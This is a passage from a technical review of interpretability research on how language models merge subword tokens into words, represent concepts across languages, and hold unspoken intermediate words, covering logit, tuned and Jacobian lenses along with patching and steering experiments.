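Kaplan and colleagues describe detokenization as two steps. Attention first brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word.

For the first step, they measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended much more to the first than single-token words did to the word before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less than they did. The second token therefore seems to draw information from the first early and mostly stop attending to it afterwards.

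Kamoda and colleagues found that the weights of GPT-2's first layer already favour this kind of attention, before the model has processed any text. They split a head's attention score for two tokens into six terms. One depends on the tokens' identities (along with a scaling factor from normalization):

token affinity = e_i M e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

e_i and e_j are the input embeddings of the current and the earlier token, and the σ's are the standard deviations that normalization divides by. M is the same query-key matrix that Dar and colleagues used to compute their table of token pairs, but they left out normalization.

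When the current token was "iens", the two earlier tokens that head 7 scored highest, out of 50,257, were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Over the whole vocabulary, this head's affinities predicted which pairs are common in web text with an AUROC of 0.88, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other terms, which depend on position, give higher scores to nearby tokens. Together with the affinities, they direct attention to nearby tokens that often form a word or name with the current one.

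The analysis covers one layer of one small model. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that it doesn't explain how the model switches this attention off for words that need no merging. They checked the affinities against how often pairs occur, so we would expect the same result whether the model has a lexicon or just keeps track of common sequences.

### Retrieving the word

For the second step, Kaplan and colleagues compared the MLPs' outputs on the misspelled words with the input embeddings. For 70% of the words, the output of at least one MLP matched the intended word, usually a few layers before the residual stream did.

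They then split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP updates at "ing" that matched "eating", and set them to zero. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

The experiment is partly circular, because the same lens selected the updates and scored the result. Taking away a vector that points towards "eating" will make the sum point less towards "eating", even if the model never uses that direction. A second test avoids the problem by looking at the model's answers. The researchers asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two:

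| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP updates removed | 74% |
| Split, updates matching the country removed | 41% |

The drop from 74% to 41% is much better evidence than the drop in recovery, because the lens was not used to score the answers. The removed updates contained something about the country that the model needed.

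Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly. They also split single-token words, and measured success by the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the last piece's vector and the vector of the intact word. Some splits work much better than others. "Po" + "or" reached 0.91, while "err" + "or" reached only 0.48. Both pairs end in the same token, so anything that distinguishes them at that position has to arrive through attention. When Busigin and Pinter patched layer 1's attention output from the successful run into the failed one, the result moved 53% of the way towards the successful word, averaged over thousands of such pairs. (They number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second.)

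They also used pairs of words that share a first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second.

As a control, the researchers patched attention between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure. The early attention has a larger effect on word pieces than on neighbouring words in general.

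Kaplan and colleagues speak of retrieving a word, which suggests that the MLP looks up a stored entry. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that the absence of a threshold rules out a discrete lookup. But scaling the output only changes how much of a vector is added to the sum, so the curve would probably be smooth even if the MLP had looked up that vector in a table. A better test would vary the signal that the MLP receives from attention and check whether its output changes gradually or jumps.

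The experiments on Llama2-7B also give different layers for where a word becomes complete. Busigin and Pinter found that the vector contained enough to close 80% of the gap after layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Kaplan and colleagues had the most success getting the model to repeat a word at layers 5 to 7, and found that split words looked most like their input embeddings at about layer 15. These criteria differ, since a vector can contain everything needed to determine a word long before it resembles that word's embedding.

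Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens by rotating the query and key vectors needed 1 to 5 layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position, like GPT-2, needed 5 to 10. The method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so it can't be used on words that the tokenizer always splits. It is still unknown whether rare words and names go through the same process.

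### Input embeddings and W_U

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they matched the vectors of split words to the input embeddings rather than to W_U, which is trained to score the next token. Llama2-7B has separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, so their success rate of over 80% doesn't mean that an ordinary logit lens, which uses W_U, would show "cats" at layer 15.

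Ordinary words can look like gibberish in the middle layers when a token's input and output vectors are almost at right angles, as in the untied OLMo-1B. A middle-layer vector could then closely match the input vector for "cats" without the logit lens showing the word.

The split-word experiment therefore shows that the model merges tokens, but not that it has a larger vocabulary. "Cats" already has a row in both the embedding and unembedding matrices, and when the word is split, the model builds a vector close to one of those rows from the pieces. Only experiments on words that are always split can test whether the inner vocabulary has additional items. Researchers can't study those items by examining the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a row for "appiness" but none for "unhappiness". Distances between its rows therefore don't directly measure how the model relates "unhappiness" to "sadness".

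### Adding the missing words

If a model can form one vector for "unhappiness", it might be able to use that vector as a new token. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama2-7B. They passed a split word through the model, found the earliest layer from which the model could repeat it, and took the last token's vector there. One linear map converted this vector into a new input row, and another converted it into a new row of W_U. They fitted both maps on tokens that already had rows, and allowed only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. A short training run then adjusted only the new rows.

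The table gives the accuracy of next-token predictions over all tokens. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that averages the embeddings of a word's pieces.

| Text | Original model | Averaged pieces | Merged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The merged vectors reduced the number of input tokens by 10.5 to 14.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged. When a new word was the correct continuation, the model predicted its token 17.1% of the time in English Wikipedia and 40.2% of the time in Arabic.

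Both methods had the same training run and the same words, so the comparison with averaging indicates that the merged vector holds something about the word that its pieces don't. A rotation was a good enough starting point, which also suggests that merged words are arranged somewhat like ordinary tokens, though the later training makes it hard to tell how similar the arrangements are.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, tested the method in fourteen languages, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tokenizers split some of these languages into far more tokens than English for the same content, about ten times as many for Odia, which is spoken in India. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, starting from merged vectors improved results by about 20 points over simpler methods.

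They also found that models assemble words gradually. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". At "ay", the model could repeat "Lay" from the first layer's vector, and at "la" it could repeat the whole name from layer 5. "Lay" and many of the other fragments they recovered were not in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Adding such fragments as tokens shortened the input further but slightly reduced performance.

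### Whether later layers use whole words

The model might form a vector for a whole word and then make little use of it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for attention heads that copy whole words from earlier in a text, unlike the already known induction heads, which copy one token at a time. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), then repeated the random sequence. At the point where "w" should come next, they measured how much each head raised the probability of "ax", the token after next. A head that raises this probability may be copying the whole word.

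These heads were mostly in the early-middle layers of Llama-2-7b. They tended to attend to the last token of a word, where the merged vector should be, whereas ordinary induction heads attended to the token they were about to copy. When random tokens replaced the name, the largest effect on the token after next was at least three times smaller, so the heads don't simply copy any two consecutive tokens.

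Ablating the word-copying heads made the model worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token-copying heads were ablated instead, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It also paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat exactly, and rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. This is good evidence that later computation draws on whole words, although the separation between the two groups was weaker for single-token words and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

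Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied an extreme case by giving models questions split into single characters. They counted an original token as recovered if its input embedding was among the five best matches for the hidden state at any position. At the best layer, about 96% of the original tokens were recovered in Gemma-2-9B, 51 to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 56 to 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the early layers reduced both recovery and answer accuracy.

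More recovery did not always mean better answers, however. Reading characters lowered Qwen's accuracy on four sets of questions by only 2 to 9 percentage points, but lowered Llama's by 31 to 36. Yang and colleagues also removed the direction of each original token from the vectors at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and very little when it began in the late ones. But they had detected the tokens with the input embeddings and removed them along the rows of the output matrix. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the loss of accuracy is weaker evidence that the model needed the recovered word.

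### A lexicon or a sense of familiarity

A lexicon in the ordinary sense is a list of separate entries, each with a meaning, and a word is either in it or not. Instead of storing such a list, the model may merge the tokens in a sequence more completely the more often that sequence appeared in training.

The results on capitals and on word-copying heads support the view that these models carry word-level content, however it is stored, and not just a measure of how familiar a word is. "France" and "Spain" are about equally familiar, but a model must distinguish them to name their capitals. Similarly, a head that helps with synonyms must carry some information about meaning.

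The evidence for separate entries is much weaker. Busigin and Pinter found that "ad" + "vanced" led to almost the same predictions as the intact word, including "technology". With "advance" + "d", the model instead predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. If the model has an entry for "advanced", it reaches that entry from one split but not from another that keeps the root intact. Success in Busigin and Pinter's experiments was also a matter of degree, and Mehta and colleagues conclude from fragments like "Lay" that the inner lexicon doesn't simply contain a word or lack it. Kaplan and colleagues themselves call it a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and the same word may be stored in more than one layer.

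"Lexicon" is therefore a reasonable name for the meanings that models attach to sequences of tokens, but it suggests a sharper boundary between known and unknown words than anyone has found. Researchers could look for such a boundary by following individual words through training. If a word has an entry, the model might start to merge its pieces suddenly, whereas familiarity should build up with each occurrence. Invented names would also help, because a model can't have an entry for a town that doesn't exist, even if the name is made of familiar pieces. Feucht and colleagues restricted their erasure experiments to known names, and left fictional towns and people who aren't famous as an open question.

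## Middle layers across languages: English words or shared concepts

A merged vector for "unhappiness" could represent an English word or an idea that any language can express. Distinguishing the two requires more than one language, because within a single language the word and the idea always occur together. Translations such as "fleur", "flower" and "花" separate them by giving one concept three different words.

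In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used this to test whether Llama-2 passes through English when it translates from French to Chinese. The model's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

### From "fleur" to "花"

One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the Chinese word, so the correct next token is "花". The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the lens decoded "flower" from the middle layers, although the prompt contained no English, and "花" from the final layer.

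To repeat this with many words, the researchers needed a way to tell which language a token belongs to. "An", for instance, is a common token in English, French and German. They therefore chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2 and have single-token English translations. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that start with the same token as their English translation, and added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. Besides translation, they had the model repeat a word and fill in a blank in a sentence.

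"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoided the tuned lens because that lens could learn to turn "flower" into "花" and hide the intermediate English that the study was meant to detect.

In translation into Chinese, the largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases:

| Layers | Top reading | Entropy of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | No suitable token | About 14 bits |
| 41–70 | English word | 1 to 2 bits |
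| 71–80 | Chinese word | Low |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is about 15 bits, so the lens's output in the first half was close to random. The smaller Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B followed the same sequence.

The English phase was weakest when the model repeated a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese token rose together with that of the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English phase is weaker when a word has its own token. The lens results may therefore depend partly on which words the output vocabulary contains.

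### Two readings

On the English-pivot reading, the model translates "fleur" into "flower", works with that word, and translates it into Chinese at the end. On the shared-concept reading, the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language, and "flower" is merely the output token closest to it. Wendler and colleagues prefer the shared-concept reading, though they add that the concepts are biased towards English.

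A three-dimensional toy model shows how a vector that doesn't encode any language could look English. The first dimension stands for language, the second for the concept, and the third for context that doesn't affect the output scores.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score for (0, 5, 12) | Score for (5, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| 花 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 3 | 7 |

The vector (0, 5, 12) has a zero in the language dimension, but the lens still shows "flower" because the English row lies closer to the concept direction. Training on mostly English text could produce rows like these. The last layers then add the target language and remove the context, which gives (5, 5, 0) and the output "花".

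If this picture is right, middle-layer vectors should lie mostly outside the directions that W_U's rows favour. Wendler and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call token energy, E:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, row) / average of cos²(row, row′)

The numerator averages over all rows of W_U and the denominator over all pairs of rows. In the toy model, the energy is 0.38 for the middle vector and 1 for the final one. In Llama-2-70B, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% when the reading switched from English to Chinese.

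The middle layers therefore hold a lot of information that the logit lens doesn't show. But an English word stored with a lot of context would also have low energy, so the measurement is consistent with both interpretations. The energy was just as low in the first 40 layers, where the lens produced no suitable word. "Concept space" and "token space" also overlap, since the rows of W_U extend into every dimension of the stream, although unevenly.

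### Evidence for an English pivot

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, use longer texts to argue for an English-centred space. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the logit lens showed the English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English.

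In Llama-3.1-70B, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words like "du" and "le" rarely did. This is consistent with the middle layers using either English words or shared concepts. A model with shared concepts would be less likely to route "du" through them, because "du" mostly serves French grammar, whereas "lake" names a concept that many languages share.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that vectors from both languages should have worked about equally well if the space were universal. However, a model that has seen far more English may produce less noisy vectors from English text, and these would steer better even if the concepts themselves were not tied to any language.

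### Code, pictures and sounds

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that models place inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their form. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a hub combining information from sight, hearing and other sources.

In the middle layers of four language models, the vectors for English sentences were more similar to the vectors for their Chinese translations than to those for unrelated Chinese sentences. The language the logit lens showed depended on the training data. From layer 17 until near the last layer, Llama-3's vectors for Chinese Wikipedia text were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the middle-layer vectors were closer to Chinese tokens even when the text was English.

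BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, also gave translations similar vectors but showed no clear pivot language in its middle layers. This favours the shared-concepts explanation, since the similarity did not seem to depend on a pivot language. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, so a pivot language may have gone undetected.

English words also appeared for inputs that weren't ordinary text:

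- After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and" over the actual next token.
- For plain red, green, blue or black images, the colour's name was the top token up to about 20% of the time in LLaVA, a model that takes images and text.
- In SALMONN, an audio model, recordings had vectors slightly more similar to their own labels than to other labels.

Wu and colleagues then changed the vectors to test whether the models use these English directions. In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) both count up from 0, but only the second writes out the start. At layer 17 of Llama-2, the researchers added the W_U row for "start" minus the row for "end" to the vectors. At the best strength, this made the model write out the start in 67% of 159 cases.

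The researchers gave Chameleon, another image model, pictures with two colours. They replaced the vectors for one colour with the W_U row for a new colour minus the row for the old one. At the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time, so the intervention didn't just make it repeat the new word for everything. In SALMONN, they moved the vectors for an animal's sound towards the name of another animal and asked whether the animal was a mammal. The probability of "yes" shifted in the expected direction, even though the inserted word was not the answer.

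These interventions show that later layers can use the output coordinates in the middle of the model, at least for some words. The interventions can't distinguish an English word from a concept close to it, because adding the row for "red" would activate either one.

The results for sentiment across languages were much weaker. Steering Llama-3 with the English words "good" and "bad" changed the average sentiment of its Chinese text from 0.178 to 0.179 or 0.161, depending on the direction of steering. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.03, so the evidence for an effect is slight.

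### Patching the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can change the concept without changing the language. They ran Llama-2-7B on two prompts, one to translate "book" from German to Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

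| Layer patched | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

A patch replaces what the vector holds, but later layers can still get information from the rest of the "lemon" prompt. By layer 12, the vector at the last position specifies the output language but not yet the concept, which the model adds several layers later. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts in several languages that found the opposite.

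The result leaves open whether the model has a common representation of "book" or a separate one for each language. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging the vectors for "book" from several languages then keeps the concept part intact:

average of (z_book + z_language) = z_book + average of z_language

The researchers averaged vectors for "book" from prompts with five different input languages, none of them English, and inserted the average at the French word for "lemon". The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the vector came from a single prompt. If each language had its own unrelated representation of "book", the average would be a meaningless mixture. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Six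 other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B, gave similar results.

Dumas and colleagues regard this as evidence for language-neutral concepts. It is good evidence against separate representations for each language, but it doesn't rule out an English pivot. If the model had turned all five words into the English "book", the average would still represent "book", and errors from the individual languages would still partly cancel.

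The model could also write definitions from the averaged vectors about as well as from the word itself. The words were simple and mostly named things one can picture. The researchers did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Subspaces for meaning and spelling

The word-copying attention heads that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b also represent a word's meaning separately from its language. When the researchers patched the outputs of 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Other heads carry information about the task. Patching their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the German word's meaning.

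Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the word-copying heads to pick out the part of a vector that carries meaning. Each head reads from the stream and writes back to it through two matrices, V and O. Adding up their products over the 80 heads gives a single matrix, the concept lens:

L = sum of O_h V_h

The researchers tested the concept lens on analogies. If the step from a country to its capital is always the same, Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. They counted an answer as correct if the right word was the nearest neighbour among all the words in the task. The lens raised accuracy from 47% for the raw vectors to 80%. A similar lens built from token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

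Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. A fairly small part of the stream is therefore enough for these analogies, and other information in the raw vectors interferes with them. The subspaces for meaning and spelling could still share dimensions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the middle layers use English words or shared concepts, because the main analogies were in English and would work with either.

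### Results that separate the readings

Models trained without English provide a clearer test. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke down its MLP computations into features and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. The features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, as they were in models whose training data was up to 90% English.

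A shared space can therefore form without English or any other dominant language. This doesn't settle how Llama-2 works, and Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still favour English.

Word order can help test whether models that show English words in their middle layers are composing English sentences internally. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gives the example of translating the German for "the red apple" into French, which puts the noun first. The logit lens on Llama 3 8B showed "apple" rather than "red" in the middle layers. When the model translated from French into German, the English adjective came first. If the model had composed an English phrase and then translated it, "red" should have come first both times. This is evidence against an internal English sentence, but the model could still look up English words one at a time.

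Patching gave evidence that the models choose word order early. The researchers patched vectors from a prompt for "red chair" in Dutch into one for "green car" in French. From layer 14, the model gave the French word for "green" instead of the French word for "car", so only the word order had changed. It switched to the Dutch word for "green" at layer 17 and to the Dutch word for "red" at layer 19. These changes came in the same order in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the effect on word order alone was generally modest.

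The choice of lens affects how much English is detected. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a probe that learns where vectors from each language lie at each layer. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the probe gave more weight to the question's language and less to English than the logit lens did. The gap was especially large in Llama-3.1 between 50% and 75% of the model's depth.

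This weakens arguments for an English pivot that rely only on the logit lens. But the probe can recognise Turkish from traces of the Turkish input even if the model is working with an English word at the same position. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine from their comparison which method is right.

Shared concepts can also depend on the languages a model was trained on. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares English-only models with models trained on English and one other language. The researchers aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts in meaning. In 32 comparisons, the concepts' positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than among English-only models. Learning a second language therefore changed how the models arranged concepts even when the words were English.

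## Unspoken words in the middle layers: the Jacobian lens

When a model translates "fleur" into "花", the intermediate "flower" still names the output. A word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but that the model needs to get from one to the other, would be better evidence for an inner vocabulary. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires such a word. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", although the prompt never mentions a spider.

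In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they had found "spider" in the model's middle layers and that replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to "6". The paper makes the strongest recent case that the content of the middle layers differs from that of the output, and it relies mainly on one tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens).

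### Turning derivatives into words

Suppose someone adds a very small vector to the residual stream at one position after layer l. The later layers carry the change forward, and it shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe the relationship. Each entry is a derivative that measures how fast one number in the final vector changes as one number in the layer-l vector changes.

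The Jacobian differs from text to text, because later layers respond to context. Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged it over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

This gives one square matrix per layer, which the lens applies before the usual readout:

JLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

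If J_l is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula is the logit lens.

The matrix corrects for the quarter turn in the earlier toy example. The middle layer holds (−0.5, 2), and later layers turn it into (2, 0.5). The Jacobian J of those later layers sends any vector (x, y) to (y, −x).

| Token | Row of W_U | Row of W_U J | J-lens score for (−0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 |
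| London | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 1 |
| the | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2.5 |

The J-lens recovers the final scores, whereas the logit lens would have given "London" the highest score. Each row of W_U J_l is the J-lens vector for one output token, and it points in the direction that, on average, raises that token's score the most.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate a word from the use a model makes of it in one context. On a prompt that asks for a capital, pushing a middle layer towards "France" leads to "Paris". Suppose that, across 100 prompts, this push raises the score of "Paris" by 5 on one prompt and the score of "France" by 1 on 50 prompts. The average increases are 0.05 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "France", so the lens labels the direction of the push "France".

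Later positions matter because a model often retrieves a fact before using it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and already looks up "basketball" at "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next token but a plausible later one. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from including later positions.

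*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobians between pairs of positions are largest when the two positions are close together or when one of them is among a few special positions in the text. It treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

### Why the tuned lens misses the intermediate word

Anthropic compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six kinds of prompt that require a known, unspoken word. On a question about the colour of Mars that did not name the planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. (The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers and number them by percentage of depth.)

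The J-lens found the unspoken word more reliably than the other lenses on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and larger on translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the unspoken word from the stream. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much.

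The tuned lens seems to have learned a shortcut from Mars to "red", like the one from a landmark to its city. Nanda argues that a derivative avoids such shortcuts because it measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to start a new chain of computation.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changed the vector's direction. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, a vector that is the same for every input. If tuned lenses for other models work the same way, the "guesses" attributed to early layers, such as "the", come mostly from the lens.

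The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Anthropic's researchers regard the J-lens's weaker predictions as an advantage, because it is meant to show intermediate steps.

### Which vectors belong to the J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions, so J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any vector, and in more than one way. Using the rows of W_U J, the toy vector (−0.5, 2) equals 1 × Paris + 0.25 × London, but it also equals 0.75 × Paris + 0.5 × the. Being a combination of J-lens vectors therefore distinguishes a vector from others only if the number of J-lens vectors in the combination is limited.

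The J-space at a layer contains every weighted sum of k J-lens vectors in which no weight is negative. Anthropic's researchers keep k small, usually 25 or less. To split a real vector, they use an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which searches for the k J-lens vectors and weights whose sum comes closest to it. That sum is the J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. With k = 1, the toy vector's J-space component is (0, 2), a multiple of the vector for "Paris". It accounts for 94% of the squared length and leaves a remainder of (−0.5, 0).

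In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors explain a much smaller share of the variance. The researchers added vectors until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

Twenty-five J-lens vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model was given a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any one point, counting every word that appeared in at least one middle layer. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet been shown. Many J-lens vectors evidently represented the same category.

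### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

J-lens readings make sense in only part of the model. Anthropic's researchers compared how the J-lens vectors are arranged at different layers and found three blocks, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. The names come from global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many of its processes. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

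| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top J-lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep rise |
| Reading favours a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero for most of the band | High | Falls |
| Same top token persists at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that J-lens vectors cover | Small | Large | Larger still |

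The late boundary agrees with other evidence for a final stage that starts at 79 to 90% of a model's depth. The evidence for the early boundary is weaker. All four measures depend on the J-lens, so their agreement adds little support, and the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the stream in early layers, so the lens could miss content there. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and also say that some models change more gradually and that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper.

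*R-lens*, a follow-up on open models, suggests that the early layers are not empty. It computes the derivatives differently, for instance by treating each normalization's divisor as a constant, so that fewer errors build up over the layers. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. In Qwen3.6-27B, the R-lens vectors formed two or three bands, compared with four or five for the J-lens.

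However, a lens based on average effects could show "Japan" at layer 2 for a vector that represents only sushi, because mentions of sushi make "Japan" more likely later in a text. The model may not have worked out the country yet. *R-lens* also reports that, in most models, removing its directions from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens directions did. This shows that the directions matter, but not that they represent the country, since removing part of the representation of "sushi" would also lower accuracy.

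### Blending two countries

One experiment tests the early boundary with a measurement that does not use the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, Anthropic's researchers replaced the country's input embedding with a blend of two:

blend = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the resulting vector h at every layer. They also recorded h_A and h_B, the vectors for the two unblended countries in the same sentence. The position of h along the line from h_B to h_A is:

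share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers, it rose roughly in step with α, so a 30% blend had a share of about 0.3. From about 38% of the model's depth, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of α. At the most ambiguous blend, some sentences ended up near one country and some near the other, with few in between.

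This is the best evidence that something in the model itself changes near the start of the workspace. But the change is gradual and starts well before that boundary, since the range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. The experiment used only 16 pairs of countries. It also shows that the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous word, not that unspoken words first become available at that depth.

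### Swapping one unspoken word for another

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers write part of the stream's vector as a weighted sum of the two words' J-lens vectors and swap the weights. In the toy example, 1 × Paris + 0.25 × London becomes 0.25 × Paris + 1 × London, which is (−2, 0.5). The J-lens score of "Paris" falls from 4 to 1, and the score of "London" rises from 1 to 4. In a real model, the swap leaves thousands of other dimensions unchanged.

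The researchers repeated the swap at every token position on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could succeed without any intermediate step if the vector for "ant" already partly encoded "6". To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate words or the answers at different layers. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

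Nanda considers a subtler alternative, in which the representation of "Paris" might be roughly that of "France" plus a direction for capital cities. A model could then detect a general Frenchness and the request for a capital separately, and add the two without using "France" as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this unlikely for Claude, because swapping intermediates in the workspace layers worked much better than swapping answers. If both words only reflected Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well.

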